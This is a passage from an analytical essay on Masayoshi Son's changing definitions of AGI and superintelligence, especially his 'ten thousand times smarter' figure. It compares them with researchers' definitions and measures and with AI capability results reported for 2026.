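He did give CNBC a much smaller multiple. He said that in the next couple of years AI would be smarter than humans in around 70% to 80% of subjects, and that in those it might be ten times smarter than average people. Griffin quotes the remark, and Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială* gives the same figures. Such an AI would be an AGI at best under his June 2024 definitions, since it would still trail people in a fifth or more of subjects. Yet in the same interview he expected superintelligence within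 two years. If AI reached ten times human intelligence after one year and ten thousand times after two, its intelligence would have to double about every five weeks in between, so it is more likely that he no longer had ten thousand in mind.

In his message for SoftBank's 2026 report, dated 24 June, Son writes that ASI will "far surpass human intelligence", but he does not say how many times smarter it will be. He writes that people should not define ASI by cognitive ability alone, and that it should also be "guided by wisdom". Wisdom here includes reason and morality, and is something intelligence lacks on its own. In 2024 he had used the word as a synonym for intelligence, something a machine could have ten thousand times as much of.

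The change makes "superintelligence" partly a term of approval. A machine that was smarter than everyone and hostile to them would be an ASI under the 2024 definition but not under this one. Son does not use the new meaning consistently. In Kyoto on 4 October 2026, he warned that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*). The warning makes sense only if a superintelligence can lack wisdom, or can obey people who lack it.

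The jobs he lists for ASI have also become more modest. It will tutor students, assist researchers, guide patients through treatment and work in robots at disaster sites. He calls it a tool, a colleague and a partner, although he told shareholders in 2023 that AI should not remain a mere tool. An AGI as good as a human genius could do much of this work, but he still ranks ASI above AGI. In an account of that month's shareholder meeting, The Next Web (2026) describes ASI as the stage he believes comes after AGI and solves problems humanity never imagined could be solved.

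The figure came up again in October, when Christine Anderson, who hosts the investment firm Blackstone's podcast *Inside Blackstone*, asked Son about AI becoming ten thousand times smarter than humans within ten years. In the Chinese account by 华尔街见闻, he answers a thousand times and says this holds however one defines it. The Chinese sentence puts the thousand after an "if", so he may have meant it as an example of a very intelligent machine rather than a new forecast. Either way, the figure can't hold under every definition, because a thousand times one person's intelligence is far less than a thousand times humanity's.

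### A changed definition or a loose number

Son may have changed his mind about what AGI and ASI are. There is good evidence that he changed the baseline, since after June 2024 he kept comparing ASI with a single human brain, to CNN that October and to South Korea's president in Seoul in December 2025. Over the same period he gave AGI a definition closer to the ordinary one. If so, the ten thousand is a real estimate of a quantity that he came to define differently.

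His dates count against that. In 2023 he expected AGI at ten times humanity's intelligence in 2033, with intelligence doubling yearly. If intelligence adds up across people and the same rate applied in earlier years, a machine equal to ten thousand people, the superintelligence he later promised shareholders within ten years, would have arrived 23 doublings earlier, in about 2010. Anyone tracking a quantity would have corrected this inconsistency. Son kept the ten thousand, changed what it multiplied and brought the date for ASI forward by about a decade.

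The other reading is that ten thousand was always a vivid way to say "far beyond us". Son asked CNN how super a superintelligence should be, which suggests that he chose the number, and he did not defend it on the podcast. He is open about shaping forecasts for an audience. He told CNBC that in 2024 he privately expected superintelligence in four years but said ten, "trying to be conservative because people get shocked". On this reading, his large numbers are aims as much as predictions. On the Blackstone podcast he advised investors to dream big because people achieve about 70% of whatever they aim for, and he described revising his ten-year picture from one day to the next.

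The traffic example is the best evidence against the loose reading, because in it Son uses ten thousand as a quantity and divides the number of accidents by it. He did so in a report to shareholders, who had reason to take the numbers seriously. But the division looks more like rhetoric than an estimate, because he gives no figures for the causes of accidents.

The loose reading explains the ASI number better, but it does not explain the change in Son's definition of AGI. Even if the multiples are read loosely, "as great as any human genius" is a far lower standard than ten times the intelligence of all humanity combined. At the June 2024 meeting, Son said AGI would come sooner than he had anticipated, in three to five years instead of ten. The shorter forecast may partly reflect new confidence in the technology, but he had also made his definition of AGI much easier to meet.

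## How researchers and forecasters define AGI and superintelligence

Son has changed his definition of AGI several times, and researchers have never agreed on one. The best-known alternatives to his all define AGI by something a tester could check, rather than by a multiple of human intelligence. These criteria include the jobs a machine can do, the share of people it outperforms and the mental abilities it has.

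### Work, rank and ability

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify which humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it also leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". An older definition from expert surveys, "high-level machine intelligence", uses a typical person as the benchmark, which machines need only match in most occupations. OpenAI now gives AGI less prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which compares the charter with the principles Sam Altman published in April.

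"Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, grades machines by how they perform relative to people. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks. A "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of those tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A machine that outperforms everyone is an ASI. The percentiles include only people who have the skill being tested, so a machine's written English is compared only with that of adults fluent in English. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition of AGI to the Exceptional grade and think many other definitions fit the Competent grade.

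The percentile scheme can mark where ASI begins but, like IQ scores, can't measure how far a machine goes beyond that point, because no rank is higher than outperforming everyone. A machine slightly better than the best person at every task gets the same top grade as one that is as far above people as people are above goldfish.

A third approach tests machines for the abilities that psychologists measure in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental skills by how people's test scores vary together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and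 writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which includes recalling the name of someone it met yesterday. Google DeepMind researchers set out a similar list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

GPT-5's total score is about twice GPT-4's, but that doesn't make GPT-5 twice as intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasize breadth and accept that other weightings would be reasonable. They warn that the total can hide a crippling gap, since a model with full marks for everything except memory storage would still score 90%. They compare AI with one educated adult and explicitly reject a baseline that combines the knowledge and skill of all educated adults, which is the kind of baseline Son used in 2023.

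The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines AI milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as an AI so capable that the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a test has the advantage of covering reliability and judgement as well as cleverness, because a company would have to weigh all three. But no company has to make the choice, so outsiders must guess what it would decide.

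Some researchers would drop the term AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are not truly general, so "as general as a human" is a poor target. They would aim for AI that specialises and can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. This target is above human level, as Son's is for ASI, but again no number is given.

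### Three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Hendrycks and colleagues adopt his definition, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a similar one, "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Bostrom also draws intelligence as a line from the mouse to Einstein, but the line has no units.

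He distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and qualitatively much smarter, as people are compared with elephants or chimpanzees.

Son's network of AGIs is a collective superintelligence, while his goldfish comparison illustrates the quality form. Bostrom's book uses the number ten thousand to illustrate speed, imagining a computer copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Son's figure is therefore clearest as a measure of speed, although he doesn't describe that form of superintelligence.

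The definition closest to Son's comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets AGI at roughly the level of the median person. It defines ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

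This gives Son's framing some support. Like these researchers, he separates human-level AI from AI far beyond it, and his 2024 definition of ASI compares it with ten thousand people or geniuses, a baseline about as large as theirs. "Ten thousand times" also conveys the scale of the idea to a hall full of customers better than a definition would. But Genewein and colleagues compare results. If a machine designs a better battery than the experts do, it has beaten them at that problem, and nobody has to work out how many times smarter it is than one of them. They also take Son's mechanism seriously, listing large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to ASI, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and self-improvement.

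### Two attempts at a number

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a formal measure of machine intelligence in 2007. It scores an agent π, meaning anything that observes and acts, by how well it does across every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

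The measure gives any agent a single score, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. It is also poorly suited to Son's "ten thousand times", because scores have a maximum, reached by an ideal agent that Hutter calls AIXI. If a person scored a tenth of the maximum, no machine could score more than ten times as high. Son's multiple would require people to score less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum, although even an agent that acts at random collects some reward in the simplest environments. The ratio between two agents' scores also depends on the programming language used to define K. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum.

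Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, has a scale that testers can use. His test shows a model the start of a sequence and asks for the next terms. One example runs Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The difficulty of an item, in bits, is

difficulty = length of the hint + log₂(steps from hint to answer)

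for whichever hint makes the total smallest. A small language model serves as the reference. It encodes the hint, so that predictable words take few bits, and then has to find the answer with the hint's help. Each extra bit doubles the search that a solver might need if it tried out possible rules systematically. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it gets half the items right.

Hernández-Orallo gave 51 items to twelve models. On his fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Sol reaches the halfway point at about 160 bits and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, at about 87, which makes Sol 1.8 times as able. Using another reference model changes both figures but gives a ratio of 1.9, so the scale behaves roughly as a ratio scale should. However, the 73-bit difference also represents several sextillion times as much search, which is an equally good reading of "times smarter".

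Son's figure can be read in two ways on this test as well. Ten thousand times as much search adds only 13.3 bits, which would take GPT-5.6 Sol from 160 to about 173. Ten thousand times as many bits would be 1.6 million, and the hint for a typical item might then be as long as a very long novel. The test covers only sequences, so it is far from a measure of general intelligence. But it shows that even with a good ratio scale, Son's claim would be unclear until he said what he was multiplying.

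### Speed, copies and task length

Son told CNN that ASI is ten thousand times the human brain. If he means the amount of thinking a mind does in an hour, a system that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person but is no better at any single step would fit his definition exactly. It would get through a 2,000-hour working year in 12 minutes and a forty-year career in eight hours. Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence.

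By Son's goldfish comparison, thinking 10,000 times faster is not the same as being 10,000 times smarter, because a goldfish that thought that much faster still could not read. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years before he announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An equally able mind running 10,000 times faster would need about six hours. An average person at that speed would get through 70,000 years of thinking in seven years. That might be enough to find the proof if hard ideas are long chains of ordinary steps, but not if some ideas are simply out of an average person's reach.

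Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the parts of a job that consist of waiting. If a research project is 95% thinking and 5% waiting for experiments, a system that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes it in 0.05 + 0.95/10,000 of the original time, which is only about 20 times faster. The system would probably also fail Genewein and colleagues' test, which requires it to match in one year what ten thousand experts do in a decade. The experts put in 100,000 years of work, while the system does only 10,000 years' worth. It could still pass if the experts wasted more than nine tenths of their effort on meetings and duplicated work.

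Genewein and colleagues estimate that the number of copies of a given model that the world can run grows about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. They multiply the annual growth in computing power per dollar (1.5-fold), spending on hardware (2.5-fold) and the efficiency of AI programs (threefold), then round the result down from about eleven. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that newer models may need more computing power. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, gives a baseline picture of superintelligence as many AGIs, each better than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. A hundred of them would do as much work in an hour as ten thousand such experts.

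More work does not produce proportionally more progress. Anthropic can run a great many copies of its models, all working much faster than humans. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that the company is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Lifland and colleagues, who report the estimate, calculate that AI alone speeds progress up about 1.7-fold, which is already ahead of what they expected but far smaller than the number of copies.

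METR also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" rose roughly 4,000-fold, from about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5. Ten thousand times GPT-2's horizon is about five and a half hours, and the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more.

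AI has already improved ten-thousandfold on a serious measure, though compared with an earlier AI, not with people. A comparison with people would need a human time horizon, which is hard to define because someone can spend a whole career on one problem. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues don't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### AI at the end of 2026

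In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). By comparison, the famously prolific mathematician Paul Erdős wrote about 1,500 papers. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

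A month later, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

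These figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year got its original version wrong. The figures do show that models that can do research mathematics still fail in this way. How much this matters depends on the definition.

| Definition | Compares AI with | Met by December 2026? |
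|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging AGI | An unskilled person | Yes, since 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | The median skilled adult, on most mental tasks | Disputed |
| OpenAI, AGI | Humans, at most valuable work | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | A well-educated adult, in all ten abilities | Very probably not |
| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | The best human researchers | No, likely in 2027 |
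| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts | No |
| Son (2024), AGI | A human genius | Unclear |

Competent AGI is the hardest grade to judge for current models. Genewein and colleagues use that grade as their definition of AGI and consider current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". The best models probably beat the median skilled adult more often than not on computer tasks that take one sitting. They do worse at jobs that require remembering months of work with the same colleagues. Morris and colleagues deliberately don't specify what percentage of tasks a model must do well to reach a grade, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached it.

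OpenAI's definition is stricter, requiring AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. AI companies know better than anyone what their models can do, and the AI Futures Project doesn't expect them to prefer AI alone to the best human researchers until 2027. If AI can't yet replace the people who build it, it probably can't outperform people at most other valuable work.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is strict in a different way, because strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail it for this reason. Newer models would score higher than GPT-5, but a model has to pass on vision and long-term memory as well as mathematics. Developers often make up for weak memory by letting a model reread long records of earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues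 count that as a workaround, not as long-term memory.

AGI as Son defined it in 2024, "as great as any human genius", could already exist or be years away, because he does not say whether a machine must match a genius at everything or only at what the genius is famous for. A model that makes progress on 372 research problems meets the standard in mathematics, but a genius such as Leonardo could also do simple tasks like counting mugs. Son's remark to CNBC about 70% to 80% of subjects is also unclear, because he did not list the subjects. OpenAI's "most" is vague too, but people could test it by agreeing on a list of jobs and a pass mark. To test Son's multiples, such as ten thousand times smarter, they would first have to agree on what to count, which could be hours of work, copies, bits or something nobody yet knows how to measure.
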